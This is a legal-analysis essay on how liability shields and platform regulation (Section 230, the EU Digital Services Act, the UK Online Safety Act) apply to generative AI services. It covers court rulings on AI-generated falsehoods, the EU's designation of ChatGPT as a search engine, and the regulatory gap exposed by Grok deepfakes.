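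State courts went further in 2026. Massachusetts's highest court let the state sue Meta over features that allegedly keep children on Instagram. It held that the claims alleged harm from "Meta's own conduct" in designing the platform and misleading the public about its safety. *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn’t Need to Repeal Section 230* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, criticizes the court for interpreting the statute afresh after more than a thousand earlier decisions. Nevada's highest court reached a similar result in April. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) reports that a New Mexico trial court followed in August, treating product design, algorithms and engagement features as outside the shield.

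In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), Meta asks the US Supreme Court to review the Nevada ruling. It argues that endless scroll, autoplay and notifications are all decisions about how to present other people's posts, and that deciding how to present material is what publishers do. Meta counts eight courts on its side and four against, and although that count comes from a party to the case, the courts do disagree. In 2024 the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, held that TikTok's recommendations were TikTok's own speech and so outside the shield. That court might have reached the opposite result in *Suddeth*. The Knight First Amendment Institute takes a middle position in a brief to New York's highest court. It would protect recommendation algorithms unless they contribute to the illegality by more than amplification, but would not protect engineering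 decisions that cause harm by themselves.

The shield has also become less useful for ending cases early. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that a company cannot immediately appeal a trial judge's refusal to grant it Section 230 protection. Stanciuc (2026), in *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*, notes that the ruling left the scope of the shield undecided while letting some 2,400 addiction lawsuits continue. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objects that small services as well as large ones will find it harder to get suits over users' speech dismissed early. A company that would eventually win may have to pay for years of litigation first. Meta and Google lost a full trial in Los Angeles over harm to a young woman's mental health. According to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*,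 Meta then asked the judge to overturn the verdict, arguing that she was addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms.

These rulings give plaintiffs a second argument against a generative service. The output may be the company's own, as in *Bouck*, and so may the design that encouraged a user to rely on it. Crowell & Moring warns that such features could also lose First Amendment protection. In August, a federal judge in California found that recommendation feeds reflect users' interests and are not the platforms' own speech. The firm infers that a company that adds new material to users' posts might be protected by neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment, but the ruling did not address Section 230 and is on appeal.

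### The EU hosting exemption

Article 6 of the DSA keeps the EU's conditions about a host's knowledge and quick removal of content. They apply only to information "provided by a recipient of the service", which in practice means a user. Marco Bassini and Andrea Palumbo, in Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026), point out that the user of a generative service provides only the prompt, and the service returns something new.

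A German case has tested this for a search engine. In January 2026 someone searched Google for the name of a publishing business and the German word for "scam". Google's AI Overview, which summarizes search results above the links, answered that the business was known for dubious practices, described subscription traps and advised readers not to pay unjustified demands. DW reports that the software had mixed in information about other companies, which really were disreputable, and invented connections between them and the publishers. On May 28, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, issued a preliminary injunction forbidding Google to repeat most of the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation.

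Google argued that it was only displaying other people's content. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports that the court disagreed because the overview was in its own words and contained claims found in no source, and because treating it like a list of links would leave the victims of such falsehoods without a remedy. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) adds that German courts had spared search engines broad duties to monitor links because the internet would be unusable without search. Users can manage without a summary above the links, so the court saw no reason to extend that exemption to it. The court also rejected the defense that users should check the sources for themselves.

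Four days later a Berlin court took a more lenient view of the same feature. A perfume company had complained that AI Overviews named its brands while recommending cheaper imitations. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) explains that the court found no trademark use by Google because the text stayed close to the search results and linked each statement to a source. The law firm finds the two decisions compatible because a court is more likely to treat an answer as the provider's own statement the further it moves from its sources. The comparison is limited because trademark law, unlike defamation law, depends on whether a company uses a sign to promote its own goods.

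The Munich decision is also weaker evidence about the DSA shield than it first appears. It is a first-instance ruling in urgent proceedings that orders Google to stop but awards no damages. TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* notes the court's point that Article 6 does not prevent national judges from ordering a service to end an infringement. The publishers might therefore have won an injunction even if Google had kept its exemption. A claim for damages would show more clearly whether the exemption covers an AI answer.

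### Whether a prompt makes the output the user's

Neither law has a special rule for prompts. Whether the liability shield applies depends on how much of the illegal content was already in the request, as four uses of the same chatbot illustrate.

If a user pastes a false accusation against a neighbor into a model and asks it to fix the grammar, the accusation is still the user's, and under *Roommates.com* the correction adds nothing to its illegality. A European court could reasonably reach the same result, since the user provided the information.

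A user may ask a chatbot for an advertisement promising impossible returns. The promise comes from the user, but the chatbot may add further false claims, as in the Reuters test. American law can treat both the user and the service as providers because its definition covers anyone responsible "in part" for creating the content. The DSA has no equivalent phrase, so a European court would probably consider whether the service had played the kind of "active role" that disqualifies a host from the exemption.

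The request for a fake intimate picture is harder, because the user chooses the victim and the subject, and may upload a photograph. But the law forbids the picture itself, which did not exist until the model made it. The Katten lawyers argue, roughly, that the model is a sophisticated pencil, but it is closer to an artist who makes an illegal drawing on commission. Both the artist and the customer are responsible for that drawing. The comparison isn't exact, because the artist understands the request and the model's owner never sees it. That difference bears on whether the company was at fault, but it doesn't make the user the sole author.

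Finally, a user asks an innocent question and receives a libel, as in *Walters* and the Munich case. The user supplied no part of the accusation. If the law still treated the output as the user's, the shield would protect the company from liability for a statement no person had made, and the victim would have nobody to sue.

A prompt therefore makes the user the provider of the output only to the extent that the prompt already contained the illegal material. But a user who posts a generated picture on a social network unconnected to the image generator has provided it to that network, which can claim its shield in the usual way. If the network's own tool made the picture, *Bouck* suggests that the company could lose the shield for the post as well.

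### A shield in exchange for duties

Courts are working out whether laws that were not written for generative services shield them from liability. Legislators could grant them a shield directly, as Bassini and Palumbo propose for the EU in a bargain they call "stick-and-carrot". Generative services would accept the DSA's duties to assess and reduce risks to society, whether they run inside a social network or stand alone. In return, they would be liable for illegal output only on the terms that apply to hosts. Bassini and Palumbo concede that the DSA fits such services poorly and that calling the output third-party content is disputable.

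They give two main reasons. First, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply before anyone builds a product around the model, and some safeguards belong in the product. A chatbot that might encourage self-harm needs warnings and a way to interrupt the conversation, as well as a well-tested model. Second, they fear that without a shield, companies could face strict liability, meaning liability without fault, for whatever comes out of a "black box". Small companies would benefit most from the bargain because they would get the protection while staying below the size at which the heaviest duties begin.

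Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230, takes the opposite view of the American law. He has said since 2023 that the shield does not cover text that ChatGPT composes, because the law protects services only from liability for what others create. Wyden agrees. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same during a Supreme Court argument that year, saying that AI that writes poetry goes beyond selecting or digesting other people's content. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in 2023 to make the exclusion explicit. They argued that AI companies should answer for their own business decisions and that Congress should not repeat with AI the mistake they believe it made with social media.

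Whether liability shields should cover content that a model writes depends on why intermediaries have them. One reason is that a platform did not write its users' posts, which does not apply when the service writes the content. A second is that nobody can check millions of posts in advance, so a platform liable for all of them would delete lawful speech to be safe. This reason partly applies to a chatbot company, which cannot read each answer before the user does and might respond to liability by refusing to discuss crimes, doctors or politicians. However, the company chooses the training data, tests the model and sets the filters, so it has more control over the output than a platform has over its users. The law also does not excuse manufacturers from liability for defects just because they cannot inspect every product perfectly.

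The Prodigy problem also remains. In *Bouck*, Seeborg held that a jury could infer Meta's knowledge of the fraud from the absurd ads that had passed through its review system. Meta replied that the review was automatic, an argument the judge called "confounding". Tushnet counters on her blog that such reasoning penalizes a company for having automated review instead of none. A chatbot company could likewise worry that its safety filters will be used as evidence against it. Article 7 of the DSA addresses a similar risk for hosts by providing that a service does not lose its exemption solely because it carries out voluntary checks. Legislators could give generative services a comparable rule about evidence without excusing them from liability for what their models write.

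That would meet one of the best arguments for the bargain with a smaller concession. The fear of strict liability also looks overstated, at least for defamation damages, where *Walters* shows that a fault requirement can protect a careful company. European liability rules vary more, so the point is weaker there. Legislators can also impose the duties without offering anything in exchange. In August 2026, the Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine, which brought OpenAI under the DSA's risk duties but left courts to decide who is liable for an individual false statement.

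### What happened when Congress cut a hole in the shield

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would make an exception to Section 230 for generative AI. Congress has once made an exception for a particular subject, sex trafficking. In 2018 it passed the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA), after courts had held that Section 230 protected the classified-ad site Backpage from trafficking victims' claims. FOSTA removed that protection against certain civil claims and state prosecutions over sex trafficking, and made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate another person's prostitution.

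Companies reacted before any court had interpreted the law. Craigslist closed its personal ads within days of the Senate vote, explaining that it could not risk its other services. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found in 2021 that the Justice Department had brought only one case under the new criminal provision in three years, and that no victim had won damages under the related civil provision. The department had seized Backpage under older laws, days before the president signed FOSTA. The auditors also reported that the market had spread across more sites, some of them abroad, which made it harder for police to gather evidence.

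Danielle Blunt and Ariel Wolf studied FOSTA's effects on sex workers in a 2020 report for the advocacy group Hacking//Hustling. Of 98 people they surveyed online, about 72 percent reported greater economic instability after the law passed, and about a third reported more violence from clients. The sample was small and not random, and FOSTA became law in the same month that Backpage closed, so the survey cannot separate their effects. Supporters of the law can also argue that its main purpose was to deter websites from hosting traffickers, which a count of prosecutions doesn't measure. But the removal of personal ads from sites like Craigslist affected many people who had nothing to do with trafficking. Later rulings narrowed the law, though the ads had been gone for years by then. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit held that victims could sue a website only if its own conduct violated the federal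 trafficking statute, and in 2023 another appeals court interpreted the crime FOSTA created as close to ordinary aiding and abetting.

An exception for AI might not repeat this pattern exactly. Craigslist could give up personal ads because they were a small part of its business, but OpenAI depends on generated text and is more likely to narrow what its chatbot will discuss. The greater risk is that ordinary platforms will overreact. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would remove a service's shield for any claim where the underlying conduct "involves the use or provision" of generative AI by that service. A social network that offered to polish users' grammar could then be sued over a libel that a user had written in full, and might drop the feature to avoid such lawsuits.

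The bill would probably change little for content that a chatbot makes up itself, since Section 230 already offers weak protection there. It would mainly affect content that a person and a model produced together. Congress could limit that effect by removing the protection only where the model supplied what made the content illegal, which is close to the existing rule from *Roommates.com*.

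## Why the EU classed ChatGPT as a search engine

Unlike liability for a false statement, which depends on who supplied it, the DSA's duties for large services depend on the type of service and its number of users. They apply only to online platforms and online search engines. ChatGPT had more than enough users, so the dispute was over whether it was a platform or a search engine at all.

### The definition, element by element

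The DSA's definition of a search engine comes from earlier EU law. In a 2016 directive on network security, EU legislators defined a search engine as a service that searches websites and "returns links". In a 2019 regulation on how platforms treat their business customers, they replaced "links" with "results in any format" and added voice requests, explaining in the preamble that the definition should be technology-neutral. The DSA's drafters kept the 2019 wording but changed "digital service" to "intermediary service".

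Article 3(j), reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3) — General Provisions*, defines a search engine by four elements. It must be an intermediary service. It must let people search "in principle, all websites", or all websites in one language. The search must start from a query, which can be about anything and can be typed, spoken or entered through some "other input". The service must return results, in any format, in which people can find information related to their request. In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) apply this definition to ChatGPT with and without web search.

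A typed prompt is clearly an "other input", but the definition covers queries that people enter "in order to perform searches", and a ChatGPT user may not have a search in mind. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) explains in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* that users no longer have to select a search mode, because ChatGPT determines when a question needs the live web. Asking which candidates are standing in a local election is a query in the ordinary sense, unlike asking for a birthday poem. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that ChatGPT searches the web for 46 percent of queries.

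**The service must search, in principle, all websites.** ChatGPT gets its results from other companies' search engines and from publishers that have agreements with OpenAI, and website owners can opt out. The words "in principle" allow for such gaps, which every search engine has. Google indexes only about 400 billion documents out of trillions of pages, according to figures that Lorente and Gardhouse cite. A shop's chatbot that searches only the shop's own catalogue would not meet this condition.

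**Results in any format.** ChatGPT returns a written answer with links to its sources. Jacob Schaal, Maximilian Lenner and Tunmise Akinyemi point out in *Searching for Answers* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that Article 3(j) does not require a list of links. Google and Bing now put generated summaries in their results and are still search engines. In the preamble to the 2024 AI Act, EU legislators also described a chatbot that searches the web and then produces "a single output that combines different sources of information" as a possible form of search engine. That passage belongs to a different law and does not bind a court interpreting the DSA, but it makes the Commission's reading unsurprising.

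Schaal and his co-authors cite research finding that people click through to websites from chatbots 95.7 percent less often than from traditional search. This makes ChatGPT a poor search engine if the purpose of one is to lead people to other sites, but if the purpose is to find information, ChatGPT may do it so well that people don't need to click. The phrase "in any format" favors the view that the purpose is to find information.

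The requirement that the service be an intermediary is the hardest to meet, for Google as much as for OpenAI. The DSA recognizes conduits, caching services and hosts as intermediaries, and does not list search engines as a separate kind. Lorente and Gardhouse report that the Council, which represents the member states, wanted to add search engines and give them the same liability terms as caching services, but the final law left this out. The preamble lists search engines among the services that may qualify, depending on how they work technically. The Commission designated Google Search and Bing in 2023, although scholars had not agreed on which category search engines belong to.

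Lorente and Gardhouse argue that search engines are hosts because they store people's queries and search histories to personalize results. This part of their argument is weak, because a host stores information at the user's request, and few people use a search engine to have their queries stored. By the same reasoning, almost any website with user accounts would be a host.

The DSA may not support what seems the more natural reason for calling a search engine an intermediary, which is that it brings website owners' information to readers. The DSA's three kinds of intermediary all handle information from a "recipient of the service", and a website owner may not become a recipient merely by letting a search company's software read the site. The preamble excludes such owners from the user count because they do not actively engage with the service.

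### Who counts as a user

Article 3(q) determines who counts toward the threshold of 45 million. An active user of a search engine is someone who has submitted a query and seen information "indexed and presented" on its interface. An index is a database of web pages that a search company builds in advance to find matches for a query quickly. When ChatGPT searches the web, its suppliers use such an index, so the people who see the answers count.

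Without web search, ChatGPT answers from its model alone. Training compresses patterns from a vast amount of text into numerical parameters, and the model's statements usually can't be traced back to a particular page. Lorente and Gardhouse concede that the word "indexed" is a potential problem, but they would still count people who use ChatGPT without web search. They cite a 2024 finding by Hernandez and colleagues that simple linear operations on a model's internal state can approximate how it retrieves many facts. On this view, the parameters serve as an index, and excluding these users because of the model's technical design would put form over substance.

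The comparison has limits. A search company can add a page published this morning, remove one after a court order and show where each result came from, but a model's developer cannot do these things reliably with the model alone. Chat without search also fits Article 3(j) poorly, because the system doesn't search any websites when the user asks a question. At one point Lorente and Gardhouse give the wording of Article 3(q) as "indexed or presented", which would cover any answer on the screen. The actual wording is "indexed and presented", so the information must be both.

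They also make a more practical argument for counting everyone. ChatGPT can search without being asked, so any user might receive an answer based on a search. The EU's General Court accepted similar reasoning in September 2025, when it dismissed a challenge by Zalando, an online fashion retailer, to its designation as a very large platform. Zalando sells its own stock alongside other sellers' goods, and it wanted to count only the people who had seen the other sellers' information. Zalando could not distinguish those people from its other users, so the court let the Commission count all 83 million. OpenAI is in a different position because it publishes a separate figure for search.

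### The designation

That figure grew quickly. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* gives 11.2 million monthly users as of October 31, 2024, the day OpenAI launched the feature widely, and an average of 41.3 million for the six months to March 2025. The average for the six months to September 2025 was 120.4 million, well over the threshold. GDN Online reported that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier then said officials were studying the numbers and that language models could fall under the DSA, but only after analysis on a "case-by-case basis".

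Officials also had to decide how much of ChatGPT to designate. Joris van Hoboken, a law professor at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Politico, in comments relayed by PYMNTS, that the Commission could designate the search function alone, as a search engine, or the whole chatbot, as a platform or service, which would make compliance much harder for OpenAI. In December 2025 a cross-party group of EU lawmakers asked the Commission whether it regarded search and conversation as one service or two, and whether treating them as two would leave gaps in the rules, according to MLex. *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (Brandstätter, 2026) notes that the assessment was still under way in April 2026, when OpenAI reported about 159 million users.

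The European Commission designated ChatGPT on August 31, 2026. OpenAI had declared an average of 159.1 million monthly EU users of the search function, about three and a half times the threshold for designation. In its brief public reasoning, the Commission described ChatGPT as an AI system that responds to prompts and queries, "including by searching the web", and concluded that it is "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine". OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, which include assessing and reducing risks to society. It could face fines of up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual revenue. The Commission will supervise ChatGPT together with the media regulator of Ireland, where the service is established.

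OpenAI did not contest the label, according to Olaizola Rosenblat. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that since 2024 the company had treated ChatGPT in its transparency reports as subject to the DSA's general rules for search engines. The designation added the top tier of duties to those rules.

The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", which is not a category in the DSA. It seems to mean that ChatGPT combines search with conversation, and that the search part is enough to make it a search engine. But the DSA's preamble provides that when a company offers some services the DSA covers and others it does not, the rules apply only to the covered services. Calling ChatGPT a hybrid therefore doesn't settle whether the DSA covers ordinary conversation.

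### Part search engine, part platform

Lorente and Gardhouse also call ChatGPT a hybrid, but they mean a combination of search engine and online platform. A service counts as an online platform only if it shares its users' information with the public. Lorente and Gardhouse apply this test separately to prompts and to custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that paying users create for particular purposes.

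OpenAI stores prompts so that users can return to old conversations, and Lorente and Gardhouse treat prompting as an implied request for storage. This is more convincing for ChatGPT than for a search engine, because people do go back to their conversations. But Lorente and Gardhouse accept that prompts do not currently make ChatGPT a platform, because a private conversation does not reach the public. Users can share a conversation with anyone who has the link, but the DSA requires information to be easily accessible to users in general, and shared conversations did not appear in a public directory or feed. Lorente and Gardhouse think a public gallery or search function for these conversations could be enough to make ChatGPT a platform, and note that Meta had already begun to show some users' chatbot conversations publicly.

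Custom GPTs are a better fit for the DSA's online platform category because they are meant for both storing and sharing what users provide. Their creators write instructions, upload documents and can publish the result for any registered user to find and use. Under the DSA's preamble, the information only has to be available to a potentially unlimited number of people, regardless of how many actually look at it.

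The argument about dissemination is incomplete even for custom GPTs. Someone who opens one sees the name and description its creator wrote, but then mostly reads new text from OpenAI's model. The creator's instructions and documents shape that text but may not appear in it. The creator has therefore published something, though perhaps not the information that would cause harm. OpenAI could also argue that custom GPTs fall under the DSA's exception for minor features, an exception that Lorente and Gardhouse do not address in their analysis of the platform definition.

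User numbers are another obstacle because, as Lorente and Gardhouse acknowledge, nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people use custom GPTs. They suggest that once ChatGPT qualified as a platform, everyone who submitted a prompt could count as an active user, because the DSA's definition includes people who ask the platform to host information. A little-used public feature could then bring a mostly private service into the top tier. The Commission was more cautious when it designated WhatsApp, applying the rules only to public channels, according to Digital Watch's *EU moves closer to decision on ChatGPT oversight*. Under the same approach, only people who used public custom GPTs would count toward a platform designation of ChatGPT.

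The platform label might also have helped OpenAI in court. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that the label would have implied that a model's output is other people's content, for which platforms are usually not liable. That is a reasonable political concern, but the legal effect would probably have been small, because the DSA's hosting exemption covers only information that a user provided, whatever label the Commission gives the service. Designating ChatGPT as a platform because of its custom GPTs would not have made the model's answers user-provided information.

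### Can the author of an answer be an intermediary?

A more basic objection to both labels is that an intermediary handles other people's information, whereas ChatGPT composes its answers. That would make OpenAI a content provider outside this part of the DSA. Philipp Hacker and colleagues made this argument about hosting in 2023, in a passage that Lorente and Gardhouse quote: users request information through prompts but "can hardly be said to provide" it, because the model produces the text. Hacker and colleagues also relied on *L'Oréal v. eBay*, reasoning that if a host can lose its protection by promoting users' offers, writing the text goes well beyond that.

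Lorente and Gardhouse concede that the model's output is not hosted content and base their argument on what users store. For search, a better reply is that the objection confuses liability for a particular sentence with the classification of the service that produced it. A company can be an intermediary when it finds and cites web pages, and an author when it writes a paragraph about them. The Munich court that held Google responsible for a false AI Overview treated the overview as Google's own statement, but Google Search remained a search engine.

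This reply works only where there are sources to find. When ChatGPT answers from its model alone, it brings the reader no identifiable page, so there is hardly anything for OpenAI to be an intermediary for. The objection by Hacker and colleagues is therefore strong for pure conversation. This is also why the drafters' change from "digital service" to "intermediary service" matters, since under the 2019 definition a court could skip the question of whose information it was.

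### What the Commission has not settled

Vermeulen and Lemoine observe that most people don't experience ChatGPT mainly as a search engine, and that the 159.1 million search users are only part of its EU audience. Stan, citing Politico's reporting, writes that a request for the names of candidates in a local election should now come under the DSA, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not, although it could also contain false information and might influence the voter more.

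Article 34 could still cover the chat function, because it requires OpenAI to assess risks from the design or functioning of its service and "related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating chat as such a system. The Commission announced that it would gain powers to investigate the functions behind the designated services and, "where applicable, any related system", but did not specify whether that includes chat.

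There are good reasons for an assessment to include at least some of the conversation outside the search itself. A user can discuss a medical problem for ten minutes before ChatGPT searches for a treatment, and the earlier exchange affects what it looks for and how it presents the results. An assessment that began with the search would miss that influence. A conversation in which ChatGPT never searches has a much weaker link to the search engine. If "related" covered every function that shares a model or an app with a search engine, the search engine definition would hardly limit what is included.

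How the DSA applies to other chatbots is also unsettled. The Commission's reasoning would fit any assistant that searches the live web for the public, but the top tier applies only above 45 million monthly EU users, and officials depend largely on companies' own counts. Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* notes that ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox had all reported crossing the threshold themselves. A chatbot inside a designated social network, such as Grok on X, raises different questions, as does a generative feature inside a designated search engine. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, the research group AlgorithmWatch is already using the DSA's data access rules to study whether Google's AI Overviews reduce visits to news sites. Before August 2026, outside researchers had no such right for ChatGPT, even when it answered a question in much the same way as AI Overviews.

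Counting only search users gives companies some room for regulatory arbitrage. A developer near the threshold could make its chatbot search less often and answer more from the model, which might make the answers less reliable. OpenAI is too far above the threshold for this to help. *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, an OpenAI compliance page, reports an average of 185.6 million search users for the six months to September 30, 2026, a number that would have to fall by about three quarters to drop below the threshold.

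The same page gives users a form for reporting illegal content under Article 16 of the DSA. That article applies to hosts, not to search engines as such. This suggests that in practice OpenAI already follows rules for more than one kind of service, much as Lorente and Gardhouse recommend, though offering the form isn't a legal admission.

Schaal and his co-authors wrote in February 2026 that no court had yet interpreted Article 3(j) for generative AI. The rulings in cases brought by Zalando and Amazon don't settle whether a chatbot can be a search engine. Zalando's case concerned how to count users, and Amazon's challenge, which the General Court dismissed in November 2025, concerned the validity of the top-tier rules for large marketplaces.

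The label may also have consequences under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest online companies. The act uses the 2019 definition of a search engine but does not require the search engine to be an intermediary service. Vermeulen and Lemoine think OpenAI could eventually face duties under the act if it met the separate tests of size and market position. But the classification can benefit chatbot companies. Under a July 2026 decision, Google must share search data with rivals, and Search Engine Journal reports that chatbots with search functions can qualify for access if they meet the act's definition of a search engine.

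### Neutral drafting or a stretched definition

Legislators had already replaced "links" with "results in any format" in the definition of a search engine, so the neutral wording covered ChatGPT's web search, which answers in paragraphs, without an amendment. Olaizola Rosenblat thinks the Commission applied the definition correctly by looking at what people can do with ChatGPT today rather than what OpenAI first built. The remaining doubt, over whether a search engine is an intermediary at all, predates chatbots.

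The Commission would be stretching the definition if it applied it to answers the model gives without searching the web. Training would have to count as indexing, and recalling a fact as searching websites, so even a chatbot with no internet connection could be searching "all websites". Schaal and his co-authors defend a broad reading partly by pointing to chatbots' risks. Those risks are a good reason to regulate chatbots, but they don't help classify them, because designation under the DSA depends on the type of service and the number of users, and the risk assessment comes afterwards.

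Some of the duties fit ChatGPT less well than the definition of a search engine does. Olaizola Rosenblat gives the example of Article 38, which requires very large services that use recommender systems to offer at least one option not based on profiling. A service that returns a ranked list could comply by showing the same order to everyone who enters the same words. ChatGPT chooses sources but writes a single answer, so it is less clear what it has ranked. Users can turn off its memory of past sessions, which might satisfy the rule, but they may still reveal their job, health and politics within a session, and ChatGPT will use all of that information. The DSA adds to the confusion by defining a recommender system as something "used by an online platform", although Article 38 also applies to search engines.

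Advertising raises a similar problem. OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT across 31 markets a week before the designation. Very large services must publish a repository of their ads and disclose the main criteria used to target them at particular groups of users. ChatGPT's advertisers instead supply "context hints" about the conversations in which they want to appear. Olaizola Rosenblat wants OpenAI to publish these hints because they would reveal whether a company had asked to appear in conversations where someone describes symptoms of an illness. She expects OpenAI might reply that a conversation is not a group of people. The Commission could address much of this through guidance, without new legislation.

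Treating chat as a system related to search would bring more of ChatGPT under the DSA's top-tier duties, but only because ChatGPT also has a search engine. This approach would be harder to apply to a companion app that never searches the web, because there would be no search function for its conversations to be related to. Yet such an app could have just as many users and encourage the same emotional dependence. If legislators want the top-tier duties to cover these apps, they should add a category for conversational services, which they could define by what the service does for users rather than by the kind of model behind it.

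## Grok and the gap in UK platform law

In January 2026, people were using the chatbot Grok to make sexual deepfakes of real women and children. Its developer, Elon Musk's company xAI, offered it both as a standalone service and as an account on X, the social network xAI had bought the year before. A deepfake could do the same harm to the person in it whichever version made it, but British platform law treated the two versions differently.

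Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023 (OSA). It contacted X on January 5 and opened a formal investigation a week later into whether the company had done enough to stop such pictures spreading and take them down quickly. On February 3, Ofcom (2026) said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, because of the way the Act applies to chatbots.

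The law left fewer loopholes for the people who used Grok this way than for the company. It was already a crime to possess sexual images of children, real or artificial, and to share an intimate image of anyone without consent. From February 6 it was also a crime to create such an image of an adult without consent, or to ask for one. The gap was in what the company had to do to prevent these crimes.

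### Three routes into the Act

The Online Safety Act regulates three kinds of service: user-to-user services, which let people share content with each other; search services, which let people search more than one website or database; and services that publish pornography, which must use "highly effective" age checks to keep children away from it. According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), a chatbot is covered if it fits one of these descriptions or is part of a service that does. A chatbot is outside the Act if it interacts only with its user, doesn't search more than one website or database, and cannot generate pornography.

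On a regulated user-to-user service, the Act's main safety duties apply only to content from users that other users may encounter. On a regulated search service, they apply only to content that people encounter in or through search results. A company can therefore run a regulated chatbot and have no duty under these rules for much of what the chatbot produces.

The image generator described earlier, which a company could offer in several forms, shows how the two tests combine.

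| Form of the generator | How the Act applies to a fake intimate picture of an adult |
|---|---|
| Part of a social network; the user posts the picture | The network must assess the risk, try to prevent such posts and remove them quickly |
| Part of a social network; the picture stays in a private chat with the bot | Probably not regulated user content, since no other user can encounter it |
| Standalone app with no sharing or search | Age checks only, if the app can make pornography |
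| Standalone app that also searches the web | A search service, but a newly made picture is generally not search content |
| Standalone app with a public gallery | A user-to-user service, with duties for the pictures in the gallery |
| Released file that people run on their own computers | No online service makes the picture, so nobody has these duties |

In February, Ofcom was still considering whether to investigate xAI's age checks. Such an investigation would do little for victims of deepfakes, because the age-check rule is meant to keep children from seeing pornography. An adult who had proved their age could make a fake intimate picture of a neighbor without the company breaching the rule.

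Rei-Anderson (2026), in *Grokking the Online Safety Act*, points out that the Act defines search results as content presented in response to a request "made by the user". It isn't clear whether this covers a search that a chatbot runs without being asked, as ChatGPT often does. ChatGPT's search function brought it under the DSA's strictest duties, but might bring few of its answers under the UK Act's duties.

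Chatbots that users create for each other are also hard to classify. In an open letter in November 2024, Ofcom said that a site offering them is a user-to-user service, and that everything these bots write is user-generated content. Rei-Anderson doubts the second claim, since other users cannot encounter a reply in someone's private chat. The text of the Act seems to support him. The bot's creator has shared the bot, but the replies are new text that a model writes for one person, much as with custom GPTs under the DSA.

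A developer could exploit these distinctions by removing the public gallery from its app. It would avoid most of its duties, while its customers could still make the same pictures and share them elsewhere.

### A business model inside a definition

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gap in the OSA to the business model that lawmakers had in mind. The Act's definitions of user-to-user and search services are technology-neutral, so the gap did not come from naming a technology that went out of date. Lawmakers have to imagine how companies carry out the activity they are regulating. If the definitions depend on that picture, a change in how companies work can take them outside the law or make it apply in unintended ways. Reed has written about this problem since 2007. Platform law was written for companies that make other people's content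 available, just as the EU's old telecoms definition, which did not cover Gmail, was written for companies that conveyed signals.

Reed and colleagues think the DSA has this problem more severely than the OSA. On their reading, the DSA requires one user to provide information and another to request it. Content that a user and a platform's AI make together may not meet the first requirement, and it is hard to argue that someone scrolling through an endless feed has requested each post. The OSA covers content "generated directly on the service by a user" as well as uploads, provided that another user may encounter it. That wording fits a picture that someone makes with Grok on X and posts there.

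Reed and colleagues still expect problems from AI agents, which choose their own steps toward a goal. They ask whether posts are user-generated if a company tells an agent to promote its business and the agent prompts a platform's own AI to write them. The Act partly answers this, because it treats content made with an automated tool that a user applies as the user's own. But that description fits less well as the agent makes more of the decisions itself.

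Standalone Grok is a simpler case and stronger evidence for their diagnosis. A person asked for each picture, so it hardly matters whether the software acted independently. The definition fails because it requires a second user, while a standalone generator can harm the person in the picture even if they have never used the service.

British politicians called this a loophole. Rei-Anderson thinks the word understates the problem, because Parliament built the whole Act around limiting the spread of content. When platforms assess their risks, for example, they must consider how "easily, quickly and widely" content may be disseminated. That matters little for a service that shows each picture to one customer. Platforms must also consider their "algorithms", a word the Act uses 22 times but never defines. It might include language models, but Rei-Anderson thinks the context suggests it means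 the systems that choose which posts people see. If Parliament only added chatbots to the list of regulated services, the duties on their developers could fail to address the harm chatbots can do.

Whether the gap is called a loophole or a structural problem matters because a wider definition would be enough to close a loophole, while a structural problem needs different duties. Rei-Anderson's reading of the Act is persuasive on the whole, but one existing duty does not depend on how content spreads. User-to-user services must manage the risk that people will use them to commit "priority offences", the crimes on which the Act's duties are strictest. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) explains that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes creating or requesting a fake intimate image of an adult a priority offence. X might then have to manage the risk that people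 will make such images with Grok, even if they never post them. Legislators could give the developer of a standalone generator the same duty with little change to its wording.

### From a promise to a power

In December 2025 the government did not yet accept that it needed new law. *UK minister asks lawmakers to point out Online Safety Act's gaps* (Hersey, 2025) reports that Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI and online safety, told Parliament that existing regulation covered AI sector by sector and asked lawmakers to tell him about any gaps.

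Two months later, after the outcry over Grok, the UK government (2026) announced an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill, then in the House of Lords. The amendment would let the government require chatbots outside the OSA to protect users from illegal content. DW quoted Prime Minister Keir Starmer as promising to make "all AI chatbot providers" comply with the Act's illegal content duties.

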